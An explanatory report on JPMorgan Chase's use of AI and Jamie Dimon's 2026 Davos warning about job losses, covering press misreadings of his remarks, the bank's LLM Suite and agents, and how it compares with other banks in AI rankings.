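# JPMorgan Chase's use of AI and Jamie Dimon's Davos warning about jobs

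## What did Jamie Dimon say at Davos, and what was he asking for?

JPMorgan Chase is the largest bank in the United States. At the end of 2025 it employed 318,512 people and held $4.4 trillion in assets, according to JPMorganChase's *Financial highlights 2025*. It provides bank accounts and credit cards to households, and its other businesses include investment banking, payments and asset management. Jamie Dimon became chief executive on 1 January 2006 and chairman a year later, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Jamie Dimon*.

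On 21 January 2026, Dimon gave a public interview at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, asked him fewer than ten questions about AI and jobs, near the start. Most of her questions were about other subjects, including NATO, tariffs, immigration and President Trump's proposal to cap credit card interest at 10%. The exchange about AI drew attention partly because JPMorgan uses the technology so heavily. *Jamie Dimon Warns A.I. May Disrupt Workers Faster Than Society Can Adapt* (Tremayne-Pengelly, 2026), a report for the *Observer*, described the bank as "leading the pack" among financial institutions that have adopted AI.

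"AI" covers several things at a bank. Older machine learning scores or classifies data, for instance by estimating the likelihood that a card payment is fraudulent. Generative AI produces text, computer code or images on request. Its most familiar form is the large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text so that they can write and answer questions. An AI agent carries out a task of several steps by itself, using software tools. Dimon told Minton Beddoes that the bank had some 500 uses for AI and that 150,000 people there used its internal language model every week. He thought agents were the step that "could change your business".

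### A forecast, a worry and a proposal

Minton Beddoes raised the subject of jobs by citing a prediction that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs might be gone in one to five years. "I don't know about that," Dimon replied, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He gave no numbers or dates in his own forecast, saying that AI would eliminate jobs, change jobs, and "probably" add some. He said the bank would use AI regardless, because its competitors and other countries would.

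Most reports led with what Dimon said next, "I do think it may go too fast for society." He said that if it did, government and business would have to act together. He was worried that people might lose jobs faster than they could train for new ones or move to where the new ones were. He did not argue that AI would leave too little work for people in the long run. A month later he contrasted AI with tractors, fertiliser and electricity, all of which took years to spread.

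For that period he proposed retraining, relocation, early retirement and income assistance for people who have lost their wages. He took the list from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme that offered retraining and income support to workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. It was an odd model, since Dimon immediately agreed with Minton Beddoes that it had failed, and said the country needed "something that works this time". He was demanding preparation more than setting out a policy, since he did not say what would make the next attempt work, how much money it would need, which agency would run it or what level of job loss would trigger help.

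Dimon had already made this demand in October 2025, when he told a conference in Washington that AI would eliminate jobs and urged government and business to work out a response. Fortune (2025) reported much the same options from that event: retraining, early retirement, and perhaps a new form of income.

### The truck drivers

At Davos, Dimon added an example, which he called a "thought exercise". There are 2 million commercial trucks in the United States. Suppose that AI one day allows their owners to push a button and run all of them without drivers. Dimon said the change "obviously makes sense" because it would mean fewer road deaths, faster deliveries and lower carbon emissions. But 2 million people would go from earning $150,000 a year to a next job that might pay $25,000. He said the owners should not do it all at once, because "you'll have civil unrest", and should instead "phase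 it in".

When Dimon retold the example in February, he said the drivers earned $120,000 on average, their next job would be stocking shelves, and the phase-in would last five years. He gave no source for the pay on either occasion. The drivers together would lose $250 billion a year in wages on the Davos figures and $190 billion on the February figures, so the argument does not depend on which set is right.

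In his example, Dimon assumes the technology delivers every benefit its supporters could ask for, and in the February version he even assumes that other jobs are available. All 2 million drivers still lose their work eventually, but he objected to their losing it on the same day. If the losses were spread evenly over five years, 400,000 jobs would go each year. Part of that reduction would need no layoffs, because employers could choose not to replace drivers lost to attrition, the retirements and resignations that happen every year anyway. The remaining drivers would be displaced workers, people whose present job the employer no longer needs, and the five years would give them time to retrain or move.

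The truck example is less helpful as a picture of what might happen at a bank. In it, pressing one button displaces one occupation, and everybody can see the damage at once. In February, Dimon described the bank's own adoption of AI as "really incremental". If hundreds of separate applications each take over a small part of many different jobs, there may never be a clear moment to delay layoffs. The total displacement could still be large, and the truck example doesn't show when a government or an employer should step in.

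### "We would agree"

Minton Beddoes asked how one could phase in AI. Dimon answered that you "just tell them" they could not lay off 2 million truckers tomorrow. He was therefore the first to raise the idea of forbidding sudden layoffs, though he was talking about truckers. Minton Beddoes then asked whether he wanted the government to tell him that he could not lay off many people at JPMorgan.

"We would agree," Dimon said, then added, "If we have to do that to save society". He was accepting a limit under an extreme condition, not asking for one, and he did not say who would judge that society needed saving, or by what measure.

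Minton Beddoes then asked whether this should happen through the government telling companies that they cannot lay people off. Dimon began his answer with "No" and said he preferred something "at more of a local level". The Forum's transcript is garbled here, but CNN's report, Isidore and Egan's *Jamie Dimon hesitates to criticize Trump*, is easier to follow. It describes somebody approaching a company like JPMorgan, offering it incentives to retrain workers, and asking whether it can "slow this down" and provide income assistance. Banking Dive, a trade publication, took this somebody to be local government. In both versions the company gets something in return for going more slowly, which is very different from a ban on layoffs.

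The last question on the subject was whether JPMorgan would have fewer employees in five years without any such arrangement. Dimon said the bank was still growing around the world, but "my guess is there'll be fewer employees". This is one of several estimates the bank has given of its future headcount, the number of people it employs at a given date. A lower headcount does not by itself mean layoffs, because attrition could account for some or all of the fall. The bank could also redeploy displaced workers, which means moving them to other jobs in the company. It could therefore displace many workers while laying off few, and its headcount alone would not show how many it had displaced or laid off.

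### Where the reports part from the transcript

The word "ban" came from the press and does not occur in the exchange about jobs. On the evening of the interview, Umoh (2026), in *Jamie Dimon says government should have power to intervene in AI-driven mass layoffs*, reported in *Fortune* that Dimon favoured local negotiations over sweeping federal mandates. By the next morning, the magazine had published a piece by Fore (2026) with a stronger headline, *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people*. Fore mentioned local incentives further down, but "welcomes" makes Dimon's reluctant consent sound like something he wanted. International Business Times UK's *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon Says He'll Hire Less People in the Next Five Years Due to AI* repeated the ban and added an error. Dimon had guessed that the bank would employ fewer people, which is different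 from hiring fewer, because a bank that hires thousands still shrinks if more people leave.

A second change to Dimon's words makes them look like a promise to his own staff. Fore quoted him as saying "I have a plan to retrain people, relocate people, income-assist people", and presented this as an idea for protecting some of the bank's 300,000-plus employees. Four days later Estrada (2026), in *How leaders like Jamie Dimon and Microsoft president Brad Smith are trying*, wrote outright that he had said it of the people on his payroll. In the Forum's transcript the sentence begins "Have plan", without the "I", and answers a question about what the US and other governments should be doing. Minton Beddoes had specified that she was asking less about JPMorgan than about public policy. Even if Dimon did say "I", he was talking about governments, as Tremayne-Pengelly reported.

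Dimon said little of substance in Davos about his own employees. After listing the kinds of help that Trade Adjustment Assistance was supposed to provide, he added, "And I think we're doing it ourselves." Later he said that the bank was not going to "kill all of our employees tomorrow because of AI". Neither remark amounts to a plan, though the *Fortune* articles give the impression that he announced one.

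When Dimon replied "We would agree", he was answering a question about layoffs, and in the same answer he said of the technology, "you're not gonna slow it down". Yet Computer Weekly's headline was *JPMorgan CEO urges slowdown of AI roll-out to 'save society'*, and Tremayne-Pengelly wrote that JPMorgan would accept a slower rollout if necessary. Computer Weekly also combined two separate answers into one quotation, which made "to save society" the reason for retraining and income support. In the transcript, the phrase appears in the exchange about limits on layoffs.

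Dimon may instead have been asking to slow the adoption of AI itself. "Phase it in" can refer to self-driving trucks as easily as to the dismissal of their drivers, and the "this" in "can you slow this down" is unclear. The two are hard to separate in trucking, since few companies would buy a driverless truck and keep paying a driver for long. They are easier to separate in an office, where a bank can install an AI system this year and let the affected team shrink over the next five years. Taken together, Dimon's answers best fit the view that companies will adopt AI as fast as they can and that society should spread out the job losses. Banking Dive used similar wording, describing companies as slowing the pace of the change that AI brings to their workforces.

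Some of the differences are simple mistakes. Umoh put the weekly users of the bank's language model at 50,000, a third of the number in the transcript. Isidore and Egan quoted Dimon as saying "We'll add some jobs probably", which sounds like a hiring plan for JPMorgan. In the transcript, he asks about AI in general, "Will it add some jobs?" The Forum's transcript also has obvious typing errors, but it includes the questions, and most of the misreadings come from leaving them out.

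### The clarification in February, and after

On 23 February 2026, Dimon took questions from analysts at the bank's annual investor event. Ebrahim Poonawala of Bank of America recalled that at Davos he had talked about policymakers "banning layoffs due to AI", and asked whether governments needed to prepare for heavy job losses. "I wasn't talking about banning layoffs," Dimon answered, according to the transcript in JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026). He said the Davos remark had been about public policy and added, "This is not JPMorgan I'm talking about." He said the bank already had "huge redeployment plans" for its own staff. It had displaced people because of AI and offered them other jobs, he said, but he did not say how many.

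The correction describes Dimon's proposal fairly, because at Davos he answered "No" when Minton Beddoes asked whether government should tell companies they cannot lay people off. It is less fair to the rest of the exchange, in which he suggested telling employers they could not lay off 2 million truckers overnight and answered "We would agree" to a question that named JPMorgan. After February, nobody can count on that answer as a commitment by the bank.

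Two days later, *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted at length from the same session with analysts, but left out the denial and repeated the claim that Dimon would welcome a government ban on mass AI layoffs.

Dimon also told the analysts that he wanted business and government to start thinking about what they would do in a crisis, though he was not predicting one. Poonawala asked whether businesses and policymakers were discussing this. Dimon said they were not really doing so and there was "just more fear". He invited the analysts to write down what they thought the policy should be.

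By March, Dimon's own answer was a little more definite. At the Hill and Valley Forum, a Washington meeting of lawmakers and technology investors, he said government could create "a system of incentives" for companies to retrain people, move them or offer them early retirement, according to GlobeSt's *Jamie Dimon sounds alarm on AI job impact* (2026), which drew on CNBC's coverage. As at Davos, he favored incentives and divided the responsibility between government and business.

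Dimon sounded much calmer in July, when he spoke with Senator Dave McCormick at a summit in Pennsylvania. He said people should "stop being breathless" about AI and jobs because technology always creates new work and "we don't really know" what AI will do (Fox Business, *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs*). He again raised the scenario from Davos, in which middle-class jobs disappear before workers can retrain, but he now described planning as protection against rapid job loss "if, in fact, it ever happened".

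## What does JPMorgan use AI for, and how widely?

JPMorgan had been using AI for more than ten years when Dimon gave his warning in Davos. For most of that time, it used machine learning in the background for payments, loans and marketing. Employees got generative AI in 2024, and AI agents followed. The bank still uses all of these, and they affect jobs differently. A better fraud model sends fewer cases to employees, while a language model changes how employees do their work.

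### Machine learning in fraud, credit and marketing

In *Letter to Shareholders*, chief operating officer Piepszak (2026) named credit, fraud and personalization as the main uses of the bank's older AI. Credit models use the records of earlier borrowers to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Personalization means choosing which offers and messages each customer sees.

Fraud detection shows how such models work. Developers train a model on millions of past payments, with a record of which were fraudulent, to find the patterns that distinguish the two groups. Before a new payment goes through, the model gives it a fraud score based on details such as the amount, merchant, location and device, and on how far these depart from the customer's habits.

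The bank's rules approve payments with low scores and decline those with very high scores. For scores in between, the bank may ask the customer to confirm the payment or send the case to an employee, who reviews the account's history, perhaps calls the customer, and releases or blocks the money. The outcome then becomes training data for the next version of the model.

Banks keep the details of their models secret because fraudsters could exploit them. JPMorgan revealed a little in *Future-Ready by Design*, a set of letters by senior executives from April 2026. Marianne Lake, who runs the consumer bank, wrote that it was introducing better models to detect suspicious logins and verifying riskier transactions inside the Chase app. Customers can therefore do some of the checking that might otherwise require a phone call with an employee.

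Fraud models still leave a lot of work for people because fraud is rare, so even an accurate model can flag mostly honest payments. Suppose that 1,000 payments in a million are fraudulent, and that a model flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 900 frauds and 9,990 honest payments, so about eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms. If developers then halve the number of false alarms, the bank will have 5,895 flagged payments to review instead of 10,890 and will still catch the same amount of fraud.

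JPMorgan describes a similar change in transaction screening, in which banks check payments for signs of financial crime, such as a recipient on a sanctions list. Doug Petno and Troy Rohrbaugh, who run the commercial and investment bank, wrote that AI had allowed the division to review more than twice the volume with half as many manual checks, which means that manual checks per transaction fell by more than three quarters. Operations staff do this work, and they also process accounts, payments, fraud claims and the like. Petno and Rohrbaugh did not say how long the change took, what kind of AI the division used or how many people had been doing the checks.

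Some of the bank's other systems carry out most of a task. Mary Callahan Erdoes, head of asset and wealth management, wrote that her division had automated nearly 75% of its equity trading and almost 85% of its foreign exchange trading. The division also uses AI to gather and analyze data for shareholder votes at more than 3,000 companies' annual meetings. Since April 2026 it has used this system for all its US votes, in place of the outside firms that advise investors on how to vote. Those firms had done part of the work that AI took over, so any effect on their jobs would not appear in JPMorgan's headcount.

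### LLM Suite

In the summer of 2024 the bank launched LLM Suite, the internal platform its staff use to access large language models. A Bloomberg report in Fortune (2024) described a memo that told employees to think of LLM Suite as a research analyst and suggested using it to write, generate ideas, solve problems with spreadsheets and summarize documents. Lawyers have since used it to analyze contracts, and bankers to draft emails and reports.

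LLM Suite is a layer of software between the bank's employees and language models, which lets the bank swap models in and out, according to American Banker's 2025 article *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*. The bank launched it with a model from OpenAI and later added models from Anthropic. Derek Waldron, the chief analytics officer, told American Banker that the bank did not want to design its systems around one model because different models would be good at different things. Some are better at reasoning, for example, and others at writing code or analyzing complex documents. The bank tests each new model for safety, security and suitability before employees can use it.

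The layer is also meant to control the bank's data. Around the time of the launch, FStech's *JPMorgan launches in-house AI chatbot as research analyst* reported that the bank barred staff from using outside chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude so that client data would stay on secure servers. Waldron said the bank knows where its data goes inside LLM Suite and does not let other companies train their models on it. The same restriction covers employees' prompts, which often contain confidential information.

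American Banker also wrote that the models "are trained on proprietary JPMorganChase data", which seems to contradict Waldron. The two statements are compatible if the bank does the training itself, and Waldron said small models can be fine-tuned for specific tasks. But much of what makes LLM Suite useful at a bank requires no training, because the software can find a relevant document in the bank's systems and pass it to the model along with the employee's question. The model uses the document for that answer but doesn't retain it.

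Before the bank connects a data source to LLM Suite, it asks whether the source is authoritative, who is responsible for it, and whether it duplicates or contradicts another source. These checks matter because a model can sound just as fluent when a bad document leads it to a wrong answer. According to The American Bazaar, the bank updates LLM Suite every eight weeks with more material from the databases and software of its main businesses.

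### How many people use it

Quartz reported in 2024 that more than 60,000 employees had access to LLM Suite. JPMorganChase reported in *LLM Suite named 2025 "Innovation of the Year" by American Banker* (2025) that the platform reached 200,000 "onboarded" users within eight months. Later in 2025, CeFPro Connect, summarizing a CNBC report, said 250,000 people had access and about half of them used it daily.

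LLM Suite spread quickly partly because of how the bank pays for it. Suppliers of generative AI usually charge per user, so managers have to decide which employees would benefit enough to justify the fee. Waldron said that because JPMorgan built its own platform, the only cost that varies is computing, so giving access to an employee who never uses it adds no cost. But heavy use costs more. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026) reported in July that the bank was advising workers to think twice about their AI usage, which is at least consistent with this.

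The best figure for actual use is Dimon's 150,000 people a week, which he gave in Davos and repeated to analysts in February. That is about 47% of the bank's employees at the end of 2025, or 60% of the 250,000 with access. AI News (2025) probably mistook access for use when it reported in December that 200,000 employees were using LLM Suite daily. Daily users cannot outnumber weekly users, and 200,000 is the same as the bank's earlier figure for people it had onboarded.

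Even the weekly figure is a poor measure of how much work has changed, because an employee who asks for one summary a week counts the same as one who uses LLM Suite all day. There is some evidence that use is becoming more serious. In JPMorganChase's transcript of the February event, Jeremy Barnum, the chief financial officer, said employees were moving beyond brainstorming and summarizing to building generative AI into the applications they use every day, through the bank's internal software connections. People who use those applications may be relying on a language model without opening LLM Suite, and it is unclear whether Dimon's number includes them.

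### From a client presentation to a 50-page document

In 2025, Waldron demonstrated LLM Suite to CNBC with a common investment banking task, preparing slides for a client. According to the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency, Waldron asked for a five-page presentation for a hypothetical meeting with the chief executive and chief financial officer of the chipmaker Nvidia, including the latest news, earnings and comparisons with similar companies.

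To answer such a request, LLM Suite has to send a language model both the request and current information about Nvidia. The bank had already begun connecting its news subscriptions and its library of earnings transcripts to the platform. The model then has to select the relevant facts, write the text and arrange it on slides. In the demonstration, all this took about 30 seconds.

Before a real meeting, a banker would still have to make sure the figures were checked, since language models sometimes make things up. FStech noted at the launch that it was unclear whether LLM Suite had this problem, and a quick demonstration cannot settle the question. The banker would also have to judge whether the companies used for comparison are sensible, because a different group can make the same client look cheap or expensive. The advice itself may depend on what the client said over dinner or turned down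 last year. AI has produced the first draft, which banks have traditionally given to junior staff.

The demonstration is better evidence of what the system can produce than of how bankers normally use it, because the meeting was imaginary and the person who runs the program chose the example.

In February, Erdoes gave analysts an example. Her division started with 200 people whose duties included control work, which required each of them to read a document of 50 pages or more, compare and contrast its contents, and ask the right questions. The bank turned this work into a set of 80 prompts so that AI could do much of the reading and comparing. By then, the technology had spread to 3,000 people across the company, and the bank had identified another 3,000 to 5,000 who could use it.

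Erdoes said the change made the work safer and less prone to error, and removed "no-joy-work" so that employees could do something more valuable. She did not give an error rate or explain how staff check the AI's answers. Still, this example matters more for jobs than the Nvidia slides do, because reading long documents against a standard list of questions is common in a bank, and good prompts written for one team are easy to share with another.

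### Software engineers and call centers

Barnum told analysts that the bank was concentrating its AI efforts where they would have the most impact, naming customer service and technology. Software engineers mainly use code assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types or write it from a plain-language description. The engineer decides what to build, then reviews and tests the result. Petno and Rohrbaugh wrote that over 90% of "our engineers" use code assistants. They were writing about the commercial and investment bank, so the figure may cover only that division. They did not say how often the engineers use the assistants or how much of the code AI writes.

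The bank has a lot of code for these tools to work on. Dimon said in February that it runs 6,000 applications. Barnum said it had shifted its focus from modernizing infrastructure to modernizing its applications' code and data, partly to benefit from AI. Engineers are therefore, to some extent, using AI to prepare the bank to make further use of it.

Barnum mentioned "call center efficiency" and personalized insights about clients, but did not describe the tools. Companies generally use generative AI in call centers to find answers to callers' questions, suggest replies and write up calls afterwards, though some let it handle the whole conversation. These approaches have very different consequences for staff, and Barnum did not say which JPMorgan uses.

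### Agents

In its June 2025 announcement about LLM Suite, JPMorgan described agents as the next step. By April 2026 the bank had introduced the Employee Assistant, which Piepszak called a personalized agent that gives employees one place to "get help and take action across the firm". She did not list the actions, so it is unclear how much the assistant does beyond answering questions.

The bank has said more about Connect Coach, a tool for advisers to wealthy clients. It has 12,000 users and includes 25 specialized agents, according to Erdoes's letter. Advisers use it to prepare for meetings, help analyze clients' portfolios and summarize calls. It also sends them unprompted suggestions, such as ideas for contacting a particular client. The adviser decides whether to act on a suggestion and talks to the client. Much of this is closer to ordinary generative AI than to a system that works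 by itself, so the number of "agents" at the bank is not a good measure of how much autonomy its AI has.

In June 2026 Waldron announced more advanced agents in another interview with CNBC. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026) reported that the bank planned to introduce them later in the year. Waldron said existing agents work on an instruction for two or three minutes, while the new ones can run for an hour or two. Press reports called the new agents "digital employees". Waldron compared them to managers because they can break a problem into parts and assign the parts to other agents.

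Running for longer is hard because mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and no mistakes are corrected, it will complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. An agent that works for two hours therefore has to be much more reliable at each step, or has to detect and fix its own errors. It also needs permission to use several programs, and each permission increases the damage it could do.

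According to CFi.CN's *摩根大通计划年内部署更强大的AI智能体 可自主运行更长时间* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, Waldron acknowledged the security problem and said that long-running agents were close to the standard for use in a large company but did not yet fully meet it. He expected the bank to have them in 2026, and agents eventually to run for days and then weeks. Quartz (2026) more optimistically took the planned rollout as a sign that the technology had largely overcome its security and governance obstacles. Waldron's own statement is the better guide, and it describes a plan, so the "digital employees" should not count among the systems the bank was already using in June.

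JPMorgan's private bank was already using an AI system that goes through market movements, clients' holdings and research reports overnight and prepares the important information for the next morning. This saves bankers reading time, which they can spend with clients. Waldron thought that each banker might eventually be able to serve 50% more clients. If so, the bank could choose to serve the same number of clients with a third fewer bankers, or keep all its bankers and look for more clients.

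JPMorgan is more cautious about agents it does not control. In October 2026, Dimon said the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them, citing security risks (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). A customer's agent and an employee's agent might use similar technology, but the bank can test its own agents, limit their permissions and switch them off.

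### Counting the uses

JPMorgan measures the spread of AI by counting "use cases", each of which is one application of AI to one task. Quartz reported more than 400 in 2024, and AI News reported more than 450 in December 2025. Dimon put the number at about 500 in January 2026. By July it was nearly 1,000, about 50 of them major.

These figures may not measure the same thing, so the jump from 500 to nearly 1,000 could partly reflect a change in what the bank counted. AI News described its 450 applications as "in production", meaning that people were using them in real work. The figures for 2024, January 2026 and July 2026 may include applications that were still in development. Barnum said in February that the bank had doubled the number in production "this year", without giving the number. If he meant 2025, and the bank finished that year with between 450 and 500 in production, it must have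 started with about 250. That is well below the 400 or more that Quartz reported in 2024, so Quartz's total probably included many that were not yet in production.

A use case can also be almost any size. A model that scores card payments for millions of customers is one use case, and so is a tool that helps a small team sort its documents. When the bank extended Erdoes's document checks from 200 people to 3,000, it was still the same application. Only about 50 of the nearly 1,000 use cases are major, which fits Dimon's description of the bank's adoption as incremental. To understand the effect on jobs, it would be more useful to know how many employees do each task and how much of their time it takes, but the bank has published that kind of information for very few of its tools.

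### Who runs AI at the bank

JPMorgan splits responsibility for AI between a central team and its individual businesses. Teresa Heitsenrether, the chief data and analytics officer, has led the bank's AI strategy since 2023 and sits on its 12-person operating committee, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Chief Teresa Heitsenrether Plans Year-End Retirement* (2026). In McKinsey's *JPMorgan Chase’s Derek Waldron on building an AI-first bank culture*, Waldron says he leads the overall AI program. The central team runs LLM Suite and decides which models and data sources employees can use.

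JPMorgan's businesses decide much of how they use AI. Petno and Rohrbaugh wrote that each business in their division has its own AI strategy, and Rohrbaugh told analysts that even small parts of the division have people who work on AI every day. Dimon said the bank was deploying AI "at a very detailed level", with ideas coming from both the top and the bottom.

The heads of the businesses discuss the results with the operating committee. Erdoes said the committee had discussed her division's document checks at a business review on the morning of the February event. Such reviews let one business copy what has worked in another. Dimon said that AI projects also come with an estimate of their net present value, which is today's value of the money they should earn or save in future. Some projects aim to increase revenue, and others to avoid costs or reduce fraud and risk. The bank makes an exception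 for some generative AI, including LLM Suite, the tool with the most users, because Dimon considers the benefits too vague to count in this way.

Heitsenrether will retire at the end of 2026, and Scot Baldry, the chief technology officer, will add her title and responsibilities to his own. He will not have a seat on the operating committee, though in February Erdoes had cited Heitsenrether's seat there as one of the reasons the bank would succeed with AI.

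## Is JPMorgan ahead of other banks?

JPMorgan was the first large bank to give its AI chief a seat on its top committee, and only five others had done the same by February 2026, according to Alexandra Mousavizadeh and Annabel Ayles in *AI remakes the org chart* (2026). They run Evident, a British company that studies AI at 50 of the world's largest banks. Tremayne-Pengelly made the broader claim in the *Observer* that JPMorgan was "leading the pack" among financial institutions using AI to boost productivity. The article mentioned the bank's 500 or so use cases but did not compare JPMorgan's productivity with any other bank's.

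### What the Evident AI Index measures

Evident publishes the best-known comparison, the Evident AI Index, which has ranked large banks since January 2023. It uses public information, including job postings, LinkedIn profiles, patents, academic papers, financial filings and executives' statements. Fortune (2024) called the method imperfect but much more objective than most other ways of judging a company's AI from outside.

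In 2025 Evident grouped more than 70 measures into four categories. *Here's the 2025 Evident AI Index* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2025) gives the category weights below and the ranks of the top three banks: JPMorgan, the US lender Capital One and Royal Bank of Canada (RBC).

| Category | Weight | What it covers | JPMorgan | Capital One | RBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 45% | Hiring and keeping people who build AI tools | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
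| Innovation | 30% | Research, patents and investments in AI companies | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Leadership | 15% | How clearly the bank communicates about AI and its returns | 1st | 20th | 3rd |
| Transparency | 10% | Responsible AI practices | 1st | 17th | 3rd |

The Index ranks banks by their visible AI activity, not their productivity. The Talent category counts the people who build AI tools, not those who use them. Investments in AI companies add to a bank's Innovation score. Citigroup has made more of these than any other bank in the Index, but owning part of a start-up does not change how Citigroup's employees work. Evident's website lists use cases, spending and returns under "outcomes", a separate area of its research. Returns affect a bank's rank mainly when its executives talk about them.

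In February 2026 JPMorgan was moving its AI research division into its individual businesses and giving less priority to open-ended research. Its Innovation score could fall if its researchers publish fewer papers, even if they use AI to improve more of the bank's daily work.

JPMorganChase (2025) describes the ranking more generously, saying in a blog post about the 2025 results that first place made it "the global leader in AI adoption among financial institutions".

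### A narrow lead over Capital One

The latest Index came out on 6 October 2026. *JPMorganChase still tops AI ranking as big-bank lead widens* (Crosman, 2026) reported that JPMorgan came first for the fifth time in five editions, again followed by Capital One and RBC. Commonwealth Bank of Australia was fourth. Euronews' *UBS only European bank in AI adoption top 10* (2026) reported that JPMorgan had widened its lead and that HSBC had dropped out of the top ten.

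The lead had been tiny a year earlier. In the 2025 Index, JPMorgan gained 9.0 points and Capital One gained 9.6, according to DIGIT, and Banking Exchange's *JPMorganChase Named Leading Bank for AI Innovation* reported that the gap between them had halved. If the 0.6 points Capital One made up were half the gap, JPMorgan led by only about 0.6 points on a scale of 100. JPMorgan had been far ahead in the first Index, scoring 62.6 against 41.4 for RBC in second place, according to *AI & Banking Progress Report*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That edition covered only 23 banks and gave Talent a weight of 40%, so its scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.

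JPMorgan probably ranked first in 2025 because of what it disclosed. It had a perfect score for Leadership, which is worth 15 points if Evident simply adds up the weighted categories. Capital One ranked 20th in that category. Even with a score of 90 out of 100, it would have trailed JPMorgan by 1.5 points there, more than twice the overall gap between them. Capital One was also behind on Transparency, so it must have been ahead on Talent and Innovation combined, which make up three quarters of the Index. Finextra's *Which banks are leading the AI adoption race in late 2025?* (2025) attributed Capital One's low marks largely to its executives' reluctance to share their plans and progress.

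### Size or intensity?

JPMorgan employs more AI specialists than any other bank in the Index, but it also has far more employees than most. About one in 40 of its employees, or roughly 8,000 people, worked on AI in 2025, compared with one in 15 at Capital One. With Capital One's proportion, JPMorgan would have had about 21,000. Commonwealth Bank had the second-highest proportion of AI staff in the 2026 Index, according to *CommBank tops Asia-Pacific AI ranking, fast-tracks engineer training* (Martin, 2026).

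Technology spending shows a similar pattern. In February 2026, Mousavizadeh and Ayles put JPMorgan's technology budget at $18 billion and Bank of America's technology spending at $14 billion, each about 20% of the bank's expenses. That is about $56,500 per employee at JPMorgan and $65,700 at Bank of America, which had 213,000 employees.

The difference is too small to put Bank of America ahead. Four months earlier, Evident had given Bank of America's budget as $13 billion, or $61,000 per employee. JPMorgan's plan to spend about $19.8 billion in 2026 would raise its figure to $62,000. A bank that hires contractors instead of employees will also appear to spend more per employee. These figures give no reason to think that JPMorgan spends more for its size than Bank of America, its closest rival in size.

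Smaller banks can also spend heavily for their size. *Davos to AI* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) reports that PNC, a regional US bank that Evident ranked 42nd, had a technology budget of roughly $3.5 billion and assets of $569 billion in January 2026. That is about $6 per $1,000 of assets, compared with $4 at JPMorgan. Assets are a rough measure of size, because a bank can add billions to its balance sheet without adding many customers or staff.

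All these budgets include ordinary technology as well as AI, and few banks separate the two. PNC's chief executive gave a partial breakdown, saying that technology spending would grow by about 10% in 2026 and that AI would account for 20% of the increase. This implies about $70 million of additional AI spending, but we can't tell from it how much PNC was already spending on AI.

Size can be an advantage even when spending per employee is ordinary. Much of the cost of building a platform such as LLM Suite is the same for 100,000 users as for 300,000, so a larger bank can give its employees a better tool for the same spending per person. It can also afford a research laboratory that a smaller bank could not justify. JPMorgan may therefore be ahead because of its size.

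### How many employees use AI

Several banks report how many of their employees use AI, but they count different things.

| Bank | Date | What the bank counted | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | January 2026 | Weekly users of LLM Suite | 47% |
| JPMorgan | Late 2025 | People with access to LLM Suite | 78% |
| Bank of America | October 2025 | Users of the assistant Erica, period not given | 90% |
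| RBC | October 2026 | Users of RBC Assist or Aiden, period not given | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs | June 2025 | People with access to GS AI Assistant | All |

RBC's share comes from a press release that reported more than 72,000 users and more than 105,000 employees (RBC, 2026). Bank of America's 90% is much higher than JPMorgan's 47%, but JPMorgan's measure is stricter because it counts weekly users, while Bank of America might count somebody who opened Erica once in a year. RBC's figure is nine months more recent than JPMorgan's.

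JPMorgan has one of the largest groups of AI users in banking, but the table does not show that its employees are more likely to use AI than those at Bank of America or RBC. Goldman gave its whole workforce access to an AI assistant while JPMorgan was still extending LLM Suite to more of its staff.

### What banks say they have gained

Estimates of financial gains are a closer measure of productivity than user counts. In 2025, seven of the 50 banks had published projected returns on their AI use cases and four had published achieved returns, according to Finextra. DIGIT reported that only JPMorgan, BNP Paribas and Singapore's DBS had done both. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) found that 16 banks had put a figure on the company-wide value of AI by the second quarter of 2026.

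JPMorgan's estimate of its value from AI was "heading more towards $2 billion" at the end of 2024, or roughly $6,300 per employee. RBC aims to get between C$700 million and C$1 billion of value from AI by 2027, or about US$4,800 to US$6,900 per employee. JPMorgan's estimate predates RBC's target date, which suggests a head start. But each bank decides for itself what counts as value and how much of it to attribute to AI, so the similar per-employee figures may not be comparable.

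Some banks have published results for particular tasks. RBC's research analysts covered an average of 14.5 companies each in 2024 and more than 17.5 by October 2026, an increase of about 21%. This measures output per worker but not the quality of the research, and RBC's AI may not have caused all of the increase. Morgan Stanley said a tool that updates old computer code had saved its developers 280,000 hours. At NatWest, a British bank that ranked 16th in 2025, AI tools write 35% of the code. JPMorgan's closest equivalent is the share of its engineers who use code assistants, which measures use rather than output.

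The US bank KeyBank said a call handled by AI costs it 25 cents and a call handled by an employee costs $9. The saving per call is probably less than the $8.75 difference, because if AI takes the simple calls, employees handle the long ones, which were always more expensive.

These examples involve different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the banks. Banks also choose which results to publish. The 50 banks announced 93 new use cases in the second quarter of 2026 and disclosed outcomes for only 27% of them, down from 41% in the previous quarter. About one in ten of those outcomes was an increase in revenue, or two or three use cases across all 50 banks. A bank may have gained a lot from AI without publishing much about it. Mousavizadeh said in a statement quoted in Finadium's *Evident* that many banks hesitate to disclose the effects of AI because of competition or scrutiny from regulators.

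Executives may also overestimate the gains. Section, an AI consultancy, surveyed 5,000 white-collar employees and found that two in five workers thought AI had no effect on their efficiency, compared with 2% of executives. The survey was not specific to banks, but most of the figures for comparing banks' AI use come from executives.

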